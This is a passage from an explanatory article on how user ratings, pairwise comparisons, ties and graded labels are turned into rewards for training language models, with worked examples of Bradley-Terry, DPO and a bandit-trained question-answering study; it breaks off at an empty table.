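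Most of the disagreement between the two methods was mild. For about 45 percent of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods picked opposite winners for only 14.2 percent of pairs, but that is still about a third of the pairs for which both picked a winner.

Thirteen workers gave the ratings and another 13 made the comparisons, so some of the conflict between ratings and comparisons must come from ordinary disagreement between people. When Bansal and colleagues checked one worker's comparisons against the majority of three others, the agreement was only 62.7 percent, even with half credit when just one side said "equal". They also collected a second set of ratings with both answers on the screen, which disagreed with the first ratings on 58 percent of pairs, nearly as often as the comparisons had.

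The question may still change what people pay attention to. For one pair of answers, workers who compared the two preferred one because it was dense and found the other dull, while workers who gave ratings marked the dense answer down. In *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) developed a statistical test for such differences and found that ratings converted to comparisons follow a different distribution from direct comparisons. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the test can't show whether ratings or comparisons are more accurate.

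### Differences that users miss

Votes may split evenly because two answers are about equally good, or because users overlook a large difference between them. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, calls these comparisons "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". Suppose two answers about a tax return are equally fluent but one gives the wrong deadline. If nobody checks the deadline, the votes will split about evenly, and a standard reward model will learn that the answers are about equally good.

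Xing describes a vote between answers A and B with a formula:

log-odds of choosing A = η + β × Δ

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B. Δ is how much better A is than B to someone who has considered everything relevant, and β is how attentive the user is. η covers habits, such as favouring the first answer or a familiar format. The Bradley-Terry model leaves out η and uses the same β for every comparison.

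When η is 0 and Δ is 2, 88 percent of users choose A if they pay full attention (β = 1), but only 52.5 percent do if β is 0.05. The share would also be 52.5 percent if users paid full attention and Δ were only 0.1. More votes of the same kind can't separate the last two cases, because the votes can only be used to estimate the product of β and Δ, which is 0.1 in both.

Low attention also makes each vote much less informative. When attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of votes a developer needs to find out which answer is better. Even if the developer already knows that the two answers differ by 2 and only needs to learn which is better, Xing's formula gives a minimum of 325 votes for 95 percent reliability when β is 0.05, compared with two votes when β is 1.

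If users' attention varies between pairs, the reward model can rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is worst. A's advantages are hard to notice, so only 60 percent of users prefer it to B and 60 percent prefer it to C. C's faults are obvious beside B, so 88 percent prefer B to C. The majority picks the better answer in every pair, but a Bradley-Terry model trained on equal numbers of votes for each pair gives B the highest score.

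Ratings don't solve this problem. A user who doesn't notice a wrong deadline in an answer will mark the answer "correct", and if most users don't notice it, the labels will look almost unanimous.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A beating B and of B beating C should add up to the log-odds of A beating C. Xing left out ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes, and analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. About 4.2 percent of the variation in the log-odds failed to add up, compared with the 2.5 percent that chance alone would produce on average. The best single set of scores fits these votes very closely, but not exactly.

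This is weak evidence about attention, as Xing acknowledges. Pooling votes from visitors who have different tastes and ask different kinds of questions could produce the same pattern. The mismatch was largest for coding questions, which are hard to check, but there was none for mathematics, which can be just as hard to check. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the result was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06).

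Recording how long users take to choose might help to tell pairs that are close from pairs whose differences are hidden. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Some people were six times as sensitive as others to the same difference. But with chatbot answers, the time would also depend on the length of the answers and the user's reading speed.

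### What people think the question means

If a developer asks which answer is better, one user may choose the more accurate answer and another the more readable one. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, tested whether a developer can influence which standard people apply. Participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle gains and loses points as it crosses a grid, then chose between pairs of paths. People can judge a path by the points it collects or by how close its decisions come to the best possible play. A path that picks up a coin but heads away from the goal may do well by the first standard and badly by the second.

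The researchers showed some participants one of these two measures beside each path, and taught others to calculate one of them. Both methods clearly moved people's choices towards the intended standard. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Each group of nine people saw one of three questions: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about immediate outcomes produced a statistically significant shift. In a version of the game with random teleportation, another wording significantly moved choices towards a standard it was not meant to encourage.

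Of these methods, only new wording would be easy for a developer to use with ordinary users, who have no reason to sit through training. A developer could ask which answer is more accurate instead of which is better, or replace "partially correct" with "incomplete" or "contains a mistake". But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied small groups judging paths in a game, and one of their questions had an effect they didn't intend. A developer would therefore need to test any new wording on the product's own users.

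## From pairwise comparisons to a reward

Once a user has picked one of two answers, the developer has to turn that choice into a reward. Developers usually assume that each answer has a hidden reward and look for the rewards that make the users' choices most likely.

### One choice, step by step

The developer samples two answers to the same prompt, A and B, usually from the model they are about to train. The reward model reads the prompt with each answer in turn and outputs one number per answer. It is typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that turns its last internal state into a single number. The Bradley-Terry model then converts the two rewards into a probability:

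P(user prefers A) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50 percent, a difference of 1.1 gives 75 percent and a difference of 2.2 gives 90 percent.

Training tries to reduce the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the user's choice. Suppose A has a reward of 2.1 and B has 1.0, so the model gives a probability of about 0.75 that the user picks A. The loss is then −log 0.75, or about 0.29, if the user picks A, and −log 0.25, or about 1.39, if the user picks B.

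To reduce the loss, the training algorithm raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's. Each change is proportional to the probability the model assigned to the outcome that didn't happen, which is 0.25 if the user picks A and 0.75 if the user picks B. If the algorithm could change the two rewards directly, with a step size of 0.1, a vote for A would widen the gap from 1.1 to 1.15 and a vote for B would narrow it to 0.95. In practice, it adjusts weights used to score every answer, so one vote also slightly changes the rewards of answers the user never saw.

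If four users compare A and B and three pick A, the pushes cancel when the gap between the rewards is 1.1. At that gap, each choice of A pushes the rewards apart by 0.25, and the one choice of B pushes them back by 0.75. If all four pick A, the pushes never cancel, and the rewards keep moving apart until the developer stops training or penalises large values.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. According to another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it needs no absolute labels. However, the procedure does not determine the absolute level of the rewards. Rewards of 102.1 and 101.0 would fit the votes as well as 2.1 and 1.0. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the rewards changes neither the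 predicted choices nor the best policy.

The developer then trains the policy to maximize the predicted reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a constant, β, times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from the starting model's. The penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of answers the reward model scores accurately, and stops it from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

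Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. For any set of rewards, a known formula gives the best policy under the penalty. It multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues solved this formula for the reward. An answer's reward is then β times the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, so the developer can put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry loss and train on the votes directly. For example, if β is 0.1 and training has made A eight times as likely as before and B half as likely, the implied reward gap is 0.1 × log 16, or 0.28, which corresponds to a 57 percent preference for A. Rafailov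 and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning on summaries and short dialogues, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Users still have to read two answers and choose one.

### Showing two answers in a working product

A comparison requires the developer to generate a second answer, and most of this extra computing produces no feedback because so few users vote. The developer also has to keep the rejected answer, because the training loss depends on both answers. Google therefore records the conversation and all the options it showed in AI Studio.

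Waiting for the slower answer in each pair makes long delays more common. If one answer in ten takes more than five seconds and the delays are independent, 19 percent of pairs will too. Copilot Arena reduces the delay by choosing faster pairs of models more often, so slow models take part in fewer comparisons. Chi and colleagues therefore kept enough randomness in the choice to cover the different pairs.

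The alternative is to show each answer as soon as it is ready. Cognition did this in Arena Mode, a feature it added to its code editor, Windsurf, in January 2026. Two AI coding agents worked on the same request, and users could vote as soon as one had finished and seemed good enough. Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* reports 40,000 votes in a week. Gemini 3 Flash beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro's low-effort setting beat its high-effort one. Cognition concluded that speed often decided the vote. Cognition's own fast model also did well, which the company admitted might look suspicious.

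That may be a fair way to rank products, since users do care about speed. But it is a problem for training a reward model, whose input includes the text of the answers but not the wait. If users chose an answer because it arrived first, training will link their choice to features of the text instead.

The developer also has to randomise where the answers appear, as Copilot Arena does with its top and bottom completions. Programmers can ignore both completions and keep working without voting.

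ChatGPT users have complained that they don't have such an easy way to opt out of comparisons. In *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, Young describes side-by-side answers on an iPad, in columns so narrow that the edges of the text were cut off. Young skipped the question or picked an answer at random when short of time. In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, another user reports deleting the chat whenever a comparison appeared.

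These are two annoyed people on a forum, so their comments don't show how common such behaviour is. But random picks shrink the fitted gap in a predictable way. If a fifth of voters pick at random and 75 percent of the rest prefer A, A's share falls to 70 percent and the fitted gap shrinks from 1.1 to 0.85. Deleted chats are harder to correct for, because the developer loses the votes of the users who dislike comparisons most.

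After a vote in a chat, the obvious rule is to continue from the winning answer. This gives users a reason to choose carefully, but it may also change what they choose. Somebody might pick the answer that is easier to build on over the one that is more accurate. If the user sends another message without voting, the product still has to put one of the answers into the history, and the developer shouldn't count that answer as the user's choice.

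### Long tasks and changed files

Two agents editing the same files would interfere with each other, so Windsurf's Arena Mode gave each agent its own worktree, a separate working copy of the project made with the version control program git. According to the feature's documentation, *Arena Mode*, pressing "X is better" discarded the other conversation and continued from the chosen one. The user's next message then went to both models, so they started the next round from the same state.

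This worked only for projects that used git, and by default git copied only the files it was tracking. An agent that needed an untracked settings file could fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, unless the user had arranged to copy that file too. A worktree also protects only files. If the task is to send an email or book a flight, the developer can't let both agents do it and then discard one result. The agents would have to stop at a draft or work in a simulation.

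Someone also has to pay for both runs. When Cognition announced Arena Mode in *Wave 14* (2026), it said it would charge the same for a double run as for a single one, and it made random pairings free for the first week. But according to the documentation, users were charged for both models, so a request to a 6-credit model and a 4-credit model used 10 credits. Users are unlikely to pay double regularly to help train a model, although some may want a second attempt at a hard problem. Superset (2026), a competitor, reports that by mid-2026 Cognition had renamed the editor Devin Desktop and retired the agent that Arena Mode ran.

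Bradley-Terry training also suits long tasks less well. It assumes two answers to the same prompt, but conversations in Arena Mode averaged three to six turns, and users could send follow-up messages to both agents or steer each one separately. If a user gives only one agent a helpful hint, the vote partly reflects that help. Even if both agents receive the same messages, a single vote at the end doesn't show which of perhaps a hundred steps led to the user's preference.

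### Ties

The Bradley-Terry model assigns no probability to ties, so a developer who adds a tie button has to decide how to handle them.

Developers often discard ties. They can also count a tie as half a win for each answer, which makes the loss the average of the losses for the two possible choices. That average is smallest when the two answers have equal rewards, so training on a tie moves their rewards closer together.

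Statisticians worked out another solution decades ago, which is to extend the Bradley-Terry model so that it predicts ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use two such extensions. The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that people can't perceive small differences. A wins only if it seems better by more than some amount α, so its chance of winning is σ(r_A − r_B − α). The Davidson model, from 1970, instead makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. Chen, Yang and colleagues set both models so that equally good answers tie half the time, which makes α about 1.1. With a reward gap of 1.1, the models then predict:

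| | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 75.0% | not possible | 25.0% |
| Rao-Kupper | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| Davidson | 40.2% | 46.4% | 13.4% |

In the Davidson model, A wins three times as often as B, as it does under Bradley-Terry. In the Rao-Kupper model, it wins five times as often, because most people who would have chosen B by a narrow margin now press "tie". A developer can therefore get different rewards from the same votes, depending on the model.

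Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the extensions on translation and summarisation. When they added near-tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with one answer still marked as the winner, the trained models got worse. The models didn't get worse when the researchers marked those pairs as ties and used either extension. Adding ties also kept the trained models closer to the starting model. However, no person had declared these ties. For translation, the researchers took the two of 32 candidates with the closest scores on an automatic quality measure. A user may press "tie" for reasons other than similar quality, such as not wanting to read either answer.

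Recent reward models for video and image editing also train on ties. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a method for generating video, trains its reward model with a version of the Rao-Kupper tie model because the plain Bradley-Terry loss often leaves a sizeable reward gap between tied videos. In image editing, one image in a tied pair can follow the instruction better while the other looks better. *EditReward* (2025) turns each such tie into two training examples with opposite winners. For a model with a single reward and the Bradley-Terry loss, this is equivalent to the half-win rule with twice the weight on each tie.

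Votes from Arena suggest that a draw often has more to do with the question than with the models. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of votes, on text, search and images, each with roughly 30 to 40 percent draws. They updated the models' ratings after each vote and used them to predict the next result. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved the predictions by 0.5 to 3 percent on average, depending on the rating system, even though draws were still among the results to be predicted. Ignoring the same number of votes at random did not improve the predictions.

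Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 questions. Draws were 37 percent more likely for the easiest questions and 35 percent more likely for the most objective ones. Draws were about as likely when the two models' overall ratings were close as when they were far apart.

This is a good reason not to treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally strong, but it doesn't follow that reward models should ignore draws. Two models that differ greatly in ability may both name the capital of France correctly, and those two answers are equally good. Arena needs one rating per model, but a reward model scores individual answers, so the draw is accurate feedback for training it.

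*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that different versions of the same model tied in 44 percent of votes and different sizes in 43 percent, compared with 35 percent for unrelated models. This would be expected if related models write similar answers. But when people did choose between related models, they favoured the better one more consistently than the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the models' results against others. Perhaps a difference is easier to spot when everything else is the same. The size of this effect depended on how ties were handled. For one type of related pair, votes were 1.37 times as decisive as for unrelated models when ties were dropped, 1.21 times with the Davidson model and 1.19 times when ties counted as half wins.

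### "Both are bad"

Arena's fourth button, "both are bad", judges the two answers against the user's own standard, much as the label "wrong" does, while a tie only compares them with each other. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and found that 17.0 percent were "both are bad" and 18.7 percent were ties. Together these roughly equal the share of draws in Tang and colleagues' data, which suggests that many of those draws were also pairs of bad answers.

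In Chen, Zheng and Zhu's model, a user presses "both are bad" if even the better answer falls below the user's quality threshold, and otherwise picks the better answer. Suppose two answers have qualities of 5 and 6 out of 10. A user with a threshold of 7 rejects both, while one with a threshold of 5.5 picks the second. If the developer counts the rejection as a tie, training pulls the two answers' rewards together even though both users think the second answer is better.

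The threshold also moves, because people become harder to satisfy over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed, and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair. In the 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share rose in every pair, and overall it went from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. Over the same months of 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat, so people had not changed their minds about which model was better.

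The rise does not seem to come from harder questions. It remained when the researchers controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, and it was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. It also appeared over time within individual voters, whom network addresses identify only imperfectly. The log contains no text, so these checks could have missed some change in the questions, though it would have to be large to explain the rise.

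A developer who gives "both are bad" a fixed low reward will treat a 2024 vote as if it meant the same as a 2023 vote. Chen, Zheng and Zhu corrected for changes in strictness by estimating each month's change from other models' votes and subtracting it, which cut the average model's upward trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer could make the same correction by continuing to show some users answers from an old, unchanged model, though those users would get worse answers.

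### Degrees of preference

Some interfaces ask how much better the chosen answer is. For Llama 3, Meta's annotators could mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, note that Meta then treated the top two levels as the same and discarded comparisons marked with the other two.

Developers who keep the levels have to assign a number to each. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three existing rules for this. The rule used for Llama 2 subtracts a margin from the reward gap before calculating the loss, so that a strong preference requires a larger gap. The rule released with HelpSteer2, a preference dataset, multiplies the loss by a number for each level. Gunter and colleagues treated each level as a probability that the chosen answer is better,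 known as a soft label. The table shows how hard each rule would push the rewards apart if the chosen answer's reward were already 1.1 higher. The ordinary loss would give a push of 0.25 at every level.

| Rule | Numbers, strongest level first | Push for "significantly better" | Push for "slightly better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Multiplied loss | 3, 2, 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
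| Soft label | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The soft label for "slightly better" is 0.75, so training stops widening the gap between the two rewards at about 1.1, whereas the other two rules keep widening it. Afsharrad and colleagues' main objection is that nobody derived any of these numbers from how people use the words. They propose ordinal regression on the reward gap, which divides the possible gaps into intervals, one for each level, and learns the thresholds between them together with the rewards. With only "better", "same" and "worse", and thresholds equally far from zero, this is the Rao-Kupper model. They report results as good as or better than those of the older rules. On new data, their model came within one level of the annotator's reply about 85 percent of the time, though one level can be the difference between a slight preference and none.

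Liu and colleagues tested how much the extra levels help by training reward models on the same pairs with four kinds of labels: a binary choice, three levels (better, same or worse), five levels, and the exact probability that the first answer is better, which they call the oracle. "Same" means that the two answers are about equally good, and both could be correct or both wrong, whereas "partially correct" describes one answer.

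The loss uses soft labels, with "same" as 0.5, and the average accuracies on RewardBench, a separate test set, were:

| Reward model | Binary | Three levels | Five levels | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 76.7% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 81.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 82.4% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding "same", and going from three levels to five added little. On pairs like those in training, the differences were all below one percentage point.

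Liu and colleagues generated these labels from a larger reward model's probabilities instead of collecting them from people. If the first answer had an 80 percent chance of being better, the simulated annotator replied "better" 60 percent of the time and "same" 40 percent, which averages 0.8. The method relies on real replies averaging out in the same way, but they may not. In the Rao-Kupper example above, the average is 0.70, while a forced choice would have given 0.75. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75 percent of people would prefer the answer. An annotator could try to apply that definition, but a user knows only their own preference.

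A further test varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. Replacing a quarter to three quarters of the pairs with ties improved both models' accuracy on similar data, but results on RewardBench rose and fell without a clear pattern. When every pair was a tie, the models learned nothing useful, because giving every answer the same reward fits such data perfectly.

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of asking people for feedback. Participants watched pairs of videos of a robot serving a drink and trained it to serve the way they liked. They answered ten questions by choosing one video or "About Equal", and ten by moving a slider with 21 positions from one video to the other. In two studies, with 18 and 14 people, the rewards learned from the slider predicted the same person's replies to new pairs significantly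 better than the rewards learned from the choices.

The participants found the choice slightly but consistently easier than the slider. They did not rate the slider as significantly more expressive, and were no more satisfied with the robot's final behaviour after using it. Wilde and colleagues think the better learning outweighs the small loss of ease. That may be right for a robot owner who answers ten questions and then benefits from the result, but a chatbot user who answers one question and probably sees no change afterwards has less reason to accept a harder one. The robot's reward also depended on only five things, such as the choice of drink and the speed, so each slider position revealed a lot about what the person wanted, whereas preferences between two long answers depend on many more things.

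## A deployed system trained on correct, partially correct and wrong

Gao and colleagues trained the question-answering system that gave the answer "Alban" on three-level labels, without a reward model. They ran the study between February and April 2023 with DeBERTaV3-base, a language model that could highlight a passage but not write one. It has fewer than 200 million parameters, few enough to train on a single consumer graphics card. Developers would be unlikely to build a chatbot on such a model today, but they could turn labels into rewards for a larger model in the same way.

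### Asking, answering and retraining

Each participant picked one of four topics, such as Wrigley Field, and then one of four aspects of it, such as its history. They wrote a question they didn't know the answer to, without seeing the paragraph the system would search. The system then showed them the paragraph with its answer highlighted, and they pressed a key for "correct", "partially correct" or "wrong". In one example, the question is when Wrigley Field was built, and the system highlights "April 23, 1914". The paragraph gives that as the date of the first home game, so a participant would have to decide whether it was close enough.

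Because people wrote their questions before seeing the paragraph, 35 to 40 percent of the questions had no answer in it. The system therefore first estimated whether the paragraph contained an answer. If so, it highlighted the passage to which it assigned the highest probability. Otherwise, it reported that the question was unanswerable.

Gao and colleagues started with a model trained on 512 questions from SQuAD2, an existing dataset, so that the first participants would get tolerable answers. In each round, they left the model unchanged while they collected about 200 labels, then trained it on those labels and deployed the new version for the next round. Half of each training batch came from the latest round and half from earlier data, a technique called rehearsal that helps a model keep what it has already learned.

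Gao and colleagues also used human input besides the labels. In every round, they used 402 questions with answers written by people to choose the training settings and the best version of the model. A developer who copied the method would need a similar set, or another way to tell when training had gone wrong.

### The reward for each label

Gao and colleagues gave each of the system's decisions its own reward:

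| What the system did | Correct | Partially correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported that there was no answer | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Decided to answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chose the highlighted passage | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

When the system answers and the user presses "wrong", the decision to answer gets a reward of 0, so training ignores it. One person asked which state the German city of Ulm is in, and the system answered "Bavaria", the state of the neighbouring town, Neu-Ulm. The label "wrong" doesn't show whether the right state appeared elsewhere in the paragraph. If it did, the system was right to answer but chose the wrong passage; otherwise, it should have reported that there was no answer.

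"Partially correct" is more informative about the decision whether to answer. If a passage answers part of the question, the paragraph contained something worth highlighting, so the decision to answer earns the full reward of 1. But the label makes little sense when the system has reported that there is no answer, and the written guidelines didn't define it for that case. One participant used it anyway after asking for the names of Radha's lovers in Hindu mythology, when the paragraph mentioned only Krishna. Such labels get a reward of 0, which discards them.

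Gao and colleagues set the penalty for wrongly reporting no answer at −1, ten times the other penalty for "wrong", because their pilot models made this error too often. A large penalty is also more useful for this decision, because the system has only two options and making one less likely makes the other more likely. By contrast, a 200-word paragraph contains 20,100 possible passages, and a penalty for one of them doesn't indicate which of the others is right.

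The reward of 0.5 for a partially correct passage also implies a judgement about what users want. A passage that is certain to be partially correct has the same expected reward as one with a 55 percent chance of being correct and a 45 percent chance of being wrong. At a reward of 0.8, the second passage would need an 82 percent chance of being correct to match the first. Someone looking up a medicine dose would probably want a different reward from someone settling a pub argument, but the system uses the same one for every user.

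### Training on "Alban"

Gao and colleagues trained this contextual bandit with REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method. For each label, REINFORCE changes the model's internal weights in the direction

α₁ × r₁ × ∇ log P(answering) + α₂ × r₂ × ∇ log P(passage)

P is the probability the model now gives to what it did, and ∇ log P is the direction that raises log P fastest. The rewards r₁ and r₂ come from the table. The factors α₁ and α₂ correct for the age of the feedback and start at 1. The formula omits a further term that keeps the model from becoming too certain about whether to answer.

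Suppose the model had an 80 percent probability of answering the question about St Albans. Among the passages, it gave 40 percent to "Alban", 25 percent to "the first British saint, Alban" and 35 percent to the rest combined. These numbers are invented. The user's label was "partially correct", so r₁ is 1 and r₂ is 0.5. If training could adjust each option's score directly, one large step, of size 1, would raise the probability of answering from 80 to 86 percent. The next table shows how the passages' probabilities would change under each label.

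| Label | Reward | "Alban" (40% before) | "the first British saint, Alban" (25% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 62% | 17% |
| Partially correct | 0.5 | 51% | 21% |
| Wrong | −0.1 | 38% | 26% |

A "partially correct" rating therefore makes the half-right answer more likely and the fuller answer less likely. The system always highlights its most probable passage, so users never rate the fuller answer. If the system sometimes showed it and users marked it "correct", the larger reward would eventually make it the more probable answer. Without that, it can become more probable than "Alban" only if training on ratings of other questions makes the model favor fuller answers in general.

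Choosing answers at random according to their probabilities would solve this, but real users would see more bad answers and the model may perform worse. In *Simulating Bandit Learning from User Feedback for Extractive Question Answering*, an earlier simulation with feedback generated from existing datasets, Gao, Choi and Artzi (2022) found that their model did better when it always gave its top answer than when it picked at random. It scored 80.0 against 73.6 on one dataset and 65.7 against 56.8 on another.

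### Correcting for old feedback

The factor α, called an inverse propensity score, is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the user saw it. If training on other questions has lowered the probability of "Alban" from 40 to 20 percent, α₂ is 0.5 and the label has half its original effect. If the probability has instead risen to 60 percent, the ratio is 1.5, but the simulation capped it at 1. Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, use the same cap to avoid overfitting to answers that people liked.

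This factor matters more for penalties than for positive rewards. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training can keep improving its objective by making one bad answer less and less likely, at the expense of everything else. The factor reduces the penalty's effect on training as the answer becomes less likely. *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (Kojima, Suhr and Artzi, 2021) found that a system trained on negative examples without the factor was largely unusable.

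The factor works less well for its original purpose, estimating from old feedback how well the current model would do. That estimate works if the old model chose its answers at random, because each answer then had a known chance of appearing. Here the model gave "the first British saint, Alban" a probability of 25 percent, but the answer had no chance of being shown, so no user labeled it and reweighting can't supply the missing label. *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (2017) describes the resulting bias as unavoidable for translation systems that always show their top output.

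Similar updates now train much larger models. *TAPERED OFF-POLICY REINFORCE* (2025) adapts REINFORCE to train language models on mathematics problems, using answers from older versions of the model.

### Results over nine rounds

Gao and colleagues collected 1,831 labels over nine rounds. To measure progress, they sometimes asked participants to answer their own question from the paragraph instead of judging the system's answer. Participants found out which task they had only after writing the question, so the resulting 869 test questions were like those the system normally received. The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 100, measures the word overlap between the system's answer and a person's answer.

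| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "correct" | 47.7% | 69.4% |
| Labelled "partially correct" | 11.5% | 14.6% |
| Labelled "wrong" | 40.8% | 16.1% |
| F1, all test questions | 39.2 | 66.6 |
| F1, questions with an answer | 55.4 | 62.0 |
| F1, questions without an answer | 12.5 | 74.1 |

The system clearly improved, although it got temporarily worse in some rounds. Most of the gain came from learning when not to answer. The first model reported "no answer" for only 5.5 percent of questions, far below the true share, and one round of training raised its score on unanswerable questions from 12.5 to 64.0. Weighted by the share of each kind of question, unanswerable ones account for about 85 percent of the overall gain in F1. The system improved only modestly at choosing passages, the task to which the reward of 0.5 applies.

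The rise in "correct" labels therefore overstates how much more useful the system became. A participant who is rightly told that the paragraph has no answer should press "correct", even though their question remains unanswered.

Participants could also have learned to ask easier questions. To check, Gao and colleagues brought back the first model in round nine and randomly assigned some questions to it. People marked 47.9 percent of its answers "correct", almost the same as in round one, so the improvement came from the model.

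Gao and colleagues estimated from 100 first-round examples that 18 percent of the labels were noisy. The system evidently learned despite this noise, as the simulation had suggested it would. In that simulation, by Gao, Choi and Artzi, randomly flipping 8 percent of the labels hardly worsened the final model, but flipping 20 percent could make learning fail if the first model was weak. They point out that real mistakes are likely to be more systematic. For example, if people regularly overlook answers near the end of a long paragraph, they will reward the system for overlooking them too, and collecting more labels won't correct this.

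The nine rounds cost $3,330. The labels cost 65 cents each, or about $1,190 in total, and the rest presumably went mainly to test answers and the marketplace's fees. A company with real users wouldn't pay for the labels but would still need the test answers.

### Changing the procedure

Gao and colleagues then compared five versions of the system at the same time, with 5,079 interactions and a budget of about $6,570. The standard version improved much as before. Retraining after every 100 labels instead of 200 gave similar results. A version that started from 128 questions instead of 512 went from 26.7 to 55.6 percent "correct" ratings in five rounds, but remained well behind the standard version.

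The version that started from a large dataset of questions about news articles did best, even though that dataset contained no unanswerable questions. Its first model had never learned to report "no answer" and would have received no feedback on that option, so Gao and colleagues made it give that response to a random 10 percent of questions in the first round.

Another version treated "no answer" as just one more passage to choose, so each label had a single reward of 1, 0.5 or −0.1. This is the simplest way to turn three labels into numbers, but the final model recognised 65 percent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 80 percent for the standard version, and rejected slightly more answerable ones. This version changed both the model's design and the rewards, so either change could explain the lower score.

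Retraining between rounds also helped. Gao and colleagues collected about 800 labels on the first model's answers and trained on them all at once, which gave an F1 of 56.6. A model trained on the same number of labels over four rounds reached 64.3. The first model predicted "no answer" for about 7 percent of questions, so only around 56 of the 800 labels would have been on those predictions. Once a retrained model predicted "no answer" more often, participants had more chances to correct it. However, the model trained all at once did better on questions that had an answer, at 60.7 against 56.9.

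Some of these differences may be due to chance. When Gao and colleagues trained the first model on ten different sets of 200 labels, the standard deviation of the F1 scores was 3.3 points overall and 11.5 points on unanswerable questions.

### What a chatbot developer can take from it

The participants were paid for every label and could check each answer against a short paragraph on the same screen. Chatbot users usually have no pay and no such paragraph, so they would probably label fewer answers and make more mistakes. Gao and colleagues removed participants who abused the task, for example by asking the same question every time, and didn't test what happens when users deliberately mislead the system.

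They set the rewards by hand after pilot studies and didn't compare different values in the main experiments. The exact values may not matter much, since Gao, Choi and Artzi tried several rewards for right and wrong answers in their simulation and found no significant difference. But their simulation had no reward for partially correct answers. Instead of setting the rewards by hand, a developer could use a reward model for graded feedback, which learns the distances between the labels from the data.

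The study also doesn't show that the middle label was useful, because it didn't test a version with only "correct" and "wrong". The simulation suggests it may not have been. Gao, Choi and Artzi tried giving partial credit according to how many words an answer shared with the right one, and the model learned no better than from right-or-wrong feedback. They suspect this is because about 85 percent of answers were either entirely right or entirely wrong. The remaining 15 percent or so is close to the share that people later marked "partially correct". A middle label could matter more for chatbots, whose longer answers are more often partly right.

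A researcher could test this without collecting new ratings, because the labels are public in the repository *Code for Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback*. They could merge "partially correct" with one of the other labels and retrain the model. This would only approximate a two-button interface, since people with two buttons might label some half-right answers "correct" and others "wrong". A test against pairwise comparisons would need new participants, because each person in the study saw only one answer.

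### Later studies by the same groups

Artzi's group at Cornell later compared two levels of feedback with three, although users didn't choose the labels. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), people described abstract shapes to an 8-billion-parameter model, which had to select the right ones. The model then reread each conversation and judged from the person's next message whether its last move had gone well. "Good, now the rabbit" would count as positive and "no, try again" as negative. Some versions also had a neutral label. The model completed 31.4 percent of games before this training, and the table shows the share each version completed after three rounds.

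| Training method | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
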